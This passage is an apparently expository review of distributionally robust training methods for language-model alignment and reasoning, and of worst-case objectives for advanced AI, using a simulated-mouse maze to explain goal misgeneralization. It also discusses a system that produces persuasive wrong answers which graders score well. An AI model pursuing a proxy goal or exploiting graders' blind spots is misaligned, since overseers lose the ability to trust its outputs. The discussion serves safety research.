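Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aimed to preserve a model's performance when users' prompts differ from those in training. They applied a total variation ball to each batch separately, so at a radius of 0.2 a single preference pair can carry more than a fifth of the batch's weight. If that pair is mislabeled, more than a fifth of the training step goes toward learning the error.

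They applied this to DPO and to reward models, which score responses for later reinforcement learning. The table gives results for Gemma-2B, as the percentage of pairs in which the model ranked the better response higher. RewardBench and MT-Bench are outside benchmarks:

| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, training distribution | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
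| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best radius improved the reward model by 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on reasoning and fell by 2.5 points on difficult chat. At the largest radius, the model did worse than guessing.

Robust DPO looks better, with a gain of 3.3 points on MT-Bench. However, its accuracy also rose steadily on the training distribution, where a robust objective would normally lower it. Mandal and colleagues did little tuning, so ordinary DPO may have been undertrained. Their algorithm also only reweights existing training pairs, and the prompts in the outside benchmarks are new.

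### Prompts, responses and labels together

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) allows shifts in the whole record, which consists of the prompt, both responses and the label. The KL version applies exponential tilting to the DPO losses at a fixed temperature. The Wasserstein version adds Gao's small-radius gradient penalty to the average DPO loss, taking the gradient with respect to a numerical representation of the record. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that the transport cost may not reflect what people consider similar.

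Xu and colleagues' clearest test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They generated training preferences from a score weighted 90% on fear and 10% on anger, then shifted the weight towards anger for evaluation. DPO got steadily worse, while both robust versions stayed stable. A KL set suits this shift because the simulated preferences are partly random, so the training data include some pairs in which the angrier response won. The adversary can give those pairs more weight.

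They also trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on preferences from a reward model and scored them on general benchmarks. With the largest model, the KL version at a temperature of 0.01 scored higher than ordinary DPO on following instructions (0.75 against 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 against 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). These benchmarks do not test performance under a change in preferences. The comparison leaves out the model's scores before preference training. A mathematics score of 0.03 suggests that ordinary DPO damaged the model, in which case the robust version may mostly have avoided that damage.

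For simple log-linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

### Wrong labels

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), also goes by the name of distributionally robust optimization, but it does the reverse of the methods above. It aims to protect training from pairs in which someone ranked the worse response higher. With ℓ for the DPO loss of a pair, the training loss is

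−β′ · log E_P[e^(−ℓ/β′)]

which weights each pair in proportion to e^(−ℓ/β′), so pairs with high losses count for less. With β′ = 0.5 and losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2, the last example gets a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.65 under the KL adversary at the same temperature. The objective is 0.29, below the average of 0.40, so this is a loss under a favourable distribution instead of the worst one.

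Wu and colleagues report that Dr. DPO produces better responses both with and without deliberately flipped labels. Like trimming, it reduces the influence of high-loss examples, though less severely, so it also risks discounting annotators whose preferences are unusual but sincere. A developer who cannot tell these annotators from careless ones doesn't know whether to give high-loss examples less weight, as Dr. DPO does, or more.

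### Tasks in reinforcement learning

By 2026, researchers were applying worst-case objectives to reasoning. Most of them built on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards the correct ones. It subtracts the prompt's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, the prompt affects the model only through a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

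The usual approach gives more weight to groups with higher losses. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, point out that this doesn't work with GRPO, because the loss can be zero both for a task the model has mastered and for one it always fails. They therefore set the task weights from the rewards. Weighting by reward alone made the weights collapse onto whichever task was worst at the time, so they also account for how fast each task is improving.

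The model's updates can still fail to reflect the task weights, because some prompts produce no gradient. Suppose two tasks have equal shares of a batch, but 80% of prompts in the first and 20% in the second produce no gradient. The first task then supplies only a fifth of the prompts that contribute to the update. The sampler corrects this by drawing four times as many prompts from the first task as from the second.

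Accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a stronger baseline that replaces prompts that produce no gradient. Average accuracy stayed competitive. The experiments used models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles, planning and other reasoning tasks. This is the most convincing result for robust training of language models so far, because the comparison includes a strong baseline and measures what the method optimizes. The models were tested on the same tasks they were trained on, so the experiments don't measure how well they would handle a new one.

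### Difficulty as the group

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort mathematics prompts into bins by how often the model has recently solved them, so they need no task labels. The bins change as the model learns. One of their two methods gives more weight to bins with high losses. The other leaves the weights unchanged and gives some bins more attempts per prompt, while keeping the average at four. In their analysis, a bin whose gradients have four times the variance should get twice as many attempts.

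They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and measured how often at least one of eight answers was correct:

| Parameters | GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are consistent but probably have little to do with robustness to distribution shift. Reallocating attempts, which reduces noise without changing the distribution of prompts, works about as well as reweighting. The reweighting adversary also bases its scores on the GRPO loss, the signal that *Multi-Task GRPO* found misleading. Early in training, it favoured prompts the model could sometimes solve over those it always failed, which is a sensible curriculum but not a worst-case weighting. Panaganti and colleagues compare only with plain GRPO in these tests, and they report each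 run at its best checkpoint. A smaller study did measure the worst group, and reweighting raised that group's accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%.

The largest model in any of these language-model experiments has eight billion parameters, well below the size of leading commercial models. The gains may not carry over to that scale, since the DoReMi proxy model got worse relative to its baseline as it grew.

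Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply an f-divergence uncertainty set within responses, giving more weight to the segments with the highest losses. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and by 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Their stated concern is that small changes in a prompt's wording or language can cause large failures. Reweighting segments of existing responses does not add reworded prompts to that set, so any protection against rewording must come from the model's ability to generalize.

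## What a worst-case objective can promise for advanced AI

Every form of DRO comes with the same guarantee, whatever its uncertainty set. If the deployment distribution Q lies in the set U, then

E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] ≤ max over Q′ in U of E_Q′[ℓ(θ, z)]

because no member of a set can exceed the set's maximum. This holds for any model, however it was trained. There is no such bound if Q lies outside the set, and the bound is only useful if the worst-case loss is low and the loss measures what people care about. With advanced AI, the main worry is a system that stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there.

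### Two policies that behave alike in training

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Suppose researchers train a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese is always in the top-left corner. The loss is 0 if the mouse reaches the cheese and 1 otherwise. Policy A directs the mouse to the cheese and policy B directs it to the top-left corner, so the mouse makes the same moves under both policies in every training maze.

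No uncertainty set that stays on the support of P can separate them:

1. A and B behave alike on every z in the support of P, so ℓ(A, z) = ℓ(B, z) there.
2. Every Q in U puts all its probability on that support, so E_Q[ℓ(A, z)] = E_Q[ℓ(B, z)].
3. This is true of every Q in U, so the two worst-case losses are equal.

The adversary can favour mazes with long corridors or distant starting points, but the cheese is in the corner of every one. A larger radius or a learned reweighting doesn't change that. If training produces A, the cause is something other than the objective, such as the network's architecture.

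A few exceptions in the data are enough to break the tie. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000, B's average loss is 0.001, but its CVaR at α = 0.001 is 1. A's loss is 0 by both measures.

### Moving the cheese

A Wasserstein adversary can create mazes that were not in the data. Suppose each maze is a grid of zeros and ones, and the transport cost is the number of entries that change. Moving the cheese changes two entries, so a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move it in 5% of the mazes, and B fails in all of those.

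But unless the mouse starts right beside the corner, the adversary can also make A fail by sealing the corner off with at most two new walls. Any smaller change leaves the cheese in the corner, where A and B act alike, so their worst-case losses are equal again.

Supervised learning adds another problem if the adversary cannot change labels. When the mouse learns from recorded moves, the adversary can move the cheese while the label is still the move toward the corner, so robust training would teach the mouse to ignore the cheese.

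The maze at least has a separate coordinate for the cheese. In text, changing a single word can make a harmless instruction dangerous, while two harmless emails may have no words in common. If the transport cost counts changed words, a radius that covers most new situations also includes gibberish, on which any model does badly, so the bound is true but useless. Measuring distance in the network's own features may not help either, since a network trained only on mazes with cheese in corners may not represent cheese and corners separately.

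### Regret instead of loss

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study policies that keep their skills in new situations but pursue a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, instead of the intended one. Their remedy is to train against the largest regret. Earlier work on DRO used regret to discount label noise that no model can avoid. Here it discounts mazes that no policy can solve:

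| Maze | Loss of A | Loss of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Policies A and B both have a largest loss of 1, but A's largest regret is 0 and B's is 1. When the researchers trained against the lowest return instead of the highest regret, about 80% of the mazes the adversary collected were unsolvable, compared with 18% of randomly generated ones. The resulting policies did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

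The theory calls each maze a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

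Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so the theorems cover every policy within ε of it. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the best average training return pursues the proxy goal and falls more than βC short in deployment. For example, if α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

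For regret, the uncertainty set contains every distribution over the levels. If the policy can see which level it is in, it can in principle be optimal in all of them, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This comparison somewhat favors regret, because getting within ε of the optimum on the worst level is much harder than getting within ε on average.

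The guarantee is also weaker if the policy cannot see everything relevant. Suppose some levels force the mouse to guess which of two identical doors hides the cheese, so even the best policy has a regret of 0.5. The minimax criterion then allows a regret of up to 0.5 in every other level, including those where the mouse could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement that addresses this.

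### Experiments with rare levels

The researchers tested three tasks, with the proxy goals of reaching the corner, reaching a dish that usually holds the cheese, and hoarding keys that are only useful for opening chests. Distinguishing levels made up 0.001% to 10% of the training levels, with 0% and 100% as baselines.

Agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels learned the proxy goal unless levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the data in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. The regret methods store levels with high estimated regret and return to them often. In the corner task, agents trained with any of these methods learned the intended goal at a 1% share, and with some methods they did so at lower shares. The strongest version also edited the stored levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in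 all three tasks at every positive share tested.

The best possible return on a level can be calculated exactly only because the mazes are small. The more practical version uses the highest return ever achieved on that level instead. In the key task, the agent rarely achieved high returns on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimated regret was too low. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

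The regret methods took about twice as long to run as ordinary training in the two cheese tasks, but ordinary training did not match their results even when given more time. In the dish task, at the lowest shares, ordinary training did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret methods after 200 million.

When the training data contained no distinguishing levels, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them, as the argument about A and B predicts. Two policies that differ only in situations no simulator can produce have the same regret in training, as well as the same loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. They expect that more capable AI would also serve as a better adversary, able to find or construct such levels. That would help with rare situations,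 but not with situations that developers cannot reproduce before deployment.

### A system that changes its own data

A deployed model can also change the distribution of the data it encounters. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it minimizes the expected loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. Such a model can differ from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

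Suppose a college tells students their predicted chance θ of finishing a course, and the prediction affects their motivation, so the actual chance is 0.2 + 0.5θ. A first model, trained on data from before any predictions, predicts 0.2. The completion rate rises to 0.3, the retrained model predicts 0.3, and the rate rises to 0.35. Repeated retraining converges to 0.4, where the prediction is correct and the expected squared error is 0.24. Minimizing that error would instead select a model that always predicts 0. Its error is lower, 0.20, because the completion rate falls from 40% to 20% and the outcome becomes easier to predict.

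The worst-case guarantee still holds if D(θ) lies in the uncertainty set, since the adversary already moves after the learner. But whether D(θ) lies in the set depends on the model. A chi-square set of radius 0.125 around the original data just includes the stable model's completion rate of 40%, but excludes the 50% that would follow from a prediction of 0.6. Shifts that followed earlier models may therefore be a poor guide to the radius a new model needs. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) combines the two ideas, describing deployment as a game in which the environment responds to the model.

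Retraining does not always converge. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), standard results guarantee convergence only if the data respond weakly to the model compared with the curvature of the loss. In the college example, a response above 1 instead of 0.5 would drive successive predictions away from the stable one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more broadly that any online algorithm whose average regret goes to zero converges to stability, however the data respond. But a stable model may still be a poor one, because stability only means that retraining would not change it.

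*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* also cites evidence that repeated training on generated text can make some kinds of text in the original distribution disappear. An adversary that only reweights the data cannot bring them back, but adding real data can stabilize the training.

### A loss that measures the wrong thing

Suppose ℓ* is the harm people want to avoid and ℓ is the loss used in training. Then

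E_Q[ℓ*] = E_Q[ℓ] + E_Q[ℓ* − ℓ]

A worst-case guarantee bounds only the first term. If graders cannot tell a persuasive wrong answer from a correct one, both get a low loss, and an adversary searching for high losses misses the wrong answer. Enlarging the set of input distributions doesn't correct the grades.

Training against regret can even amplify such an error. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the corner in the few mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. A policy that seeks the cheese then has high regret in those mazes, so the adversary selects them more often, which trains the mouse to seek the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare cases like these.

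Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that distribution shift is inevitable in general settings, and that no reward function fixed in advance can resolve the uncertainty the shift creates. Plaut's research agenda therefore begins with detecting unfamiliar situations.

### When the worst case matters

In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler divides the alignment problem into two parts, a division he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. The first is judging a system's actions well enough to train it. The second is avoiding catastrophes, which is the only part a worst-case objective addresses.

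Christiano's case for worst-case objectives applies only when stakes are high. *Low Stakes Alignment* argues that if no single decision matters much, developers can train on the decisions that actually arise and focus on average performance. The system may do badly for a while after a distribution shift, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

This reasoning fails if a single decision can cause irreversible harm. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster on the first day is 63%, yet a test of 100,000 decisions would contain no disasters about 90% of the time.

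Christiano also distinguishes failures of competence from failures in which a capable system pursues an unintended goal. Preventing only the second kind is a more modest aim than keeping the loss low everywhere. A mouse getting lost in a strange maze would not count as a failure of the second kind, so the adversary would gain nothing by walling in the cheese.

An adversary could also examine the model's internal computations. Policies A and B make the same moves in training, but one may compute the location of the cheese and the other only the location of the corner. The proof that they are indistinguishable covers only their losses, so interpretability could in principle tell them apart, though researchers would still need to recognize the difference inside a large network.

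### Infra-Bayesianism and the charge of paralysis

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) applies worst-case reasoning to an agent whose environment is too complex for it to model exactly. The agent can still learn some properties of the environment, for example that every other bit in a sequence is 0. A hypothesis is therefore a closed convex set containing every distribution with the property. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes its minimum expected utility over the set, so if the true environment belongs to the set, the agent's expected utility is at least that minimum.

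The theory adds a rule for updating these sets. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent records the utility it would have expected in them. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

Such an agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses using ordinary prior probabilities. This is the reply to the common objection that the agent would be paralysed because something terrible might happen whatever it does. Suppose it gives 95% probability to a hypothesis under which two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.3, and 5% to one under which anything could happen and both are worth 0. The actions score 0.665 and 0.285, so the second hypothesis does not affect the choice.

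The objection is stronger if the agent has no probabilities for the two hypotheses. Both actions then have a worst-case score of 0, so the agent chooses a third action that guarantees 0.2 under either hypothesis. It still acts, but it gives up most of what it could have gained.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured this cost with the first working agent of this kind. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better lever sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no probability for whether its world was risky, while the Bayesian agents did:

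| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In a safe world, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to the regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent was clearly better only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong.

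Aryal and colleagues also tested an environment that responds to the agent's policy, as in performative prediction. One box always contains $1, and a second contains $10 only if a predictor forecasts that the agent will leave the first box. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the second box earns 10a dollars on average, and taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − a). Leaving the dollar is better when a exceeds 0.55, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and the implementation handles only small problems in which the state never changes. Extending it to large models and decisions with several steps is still an open problem.
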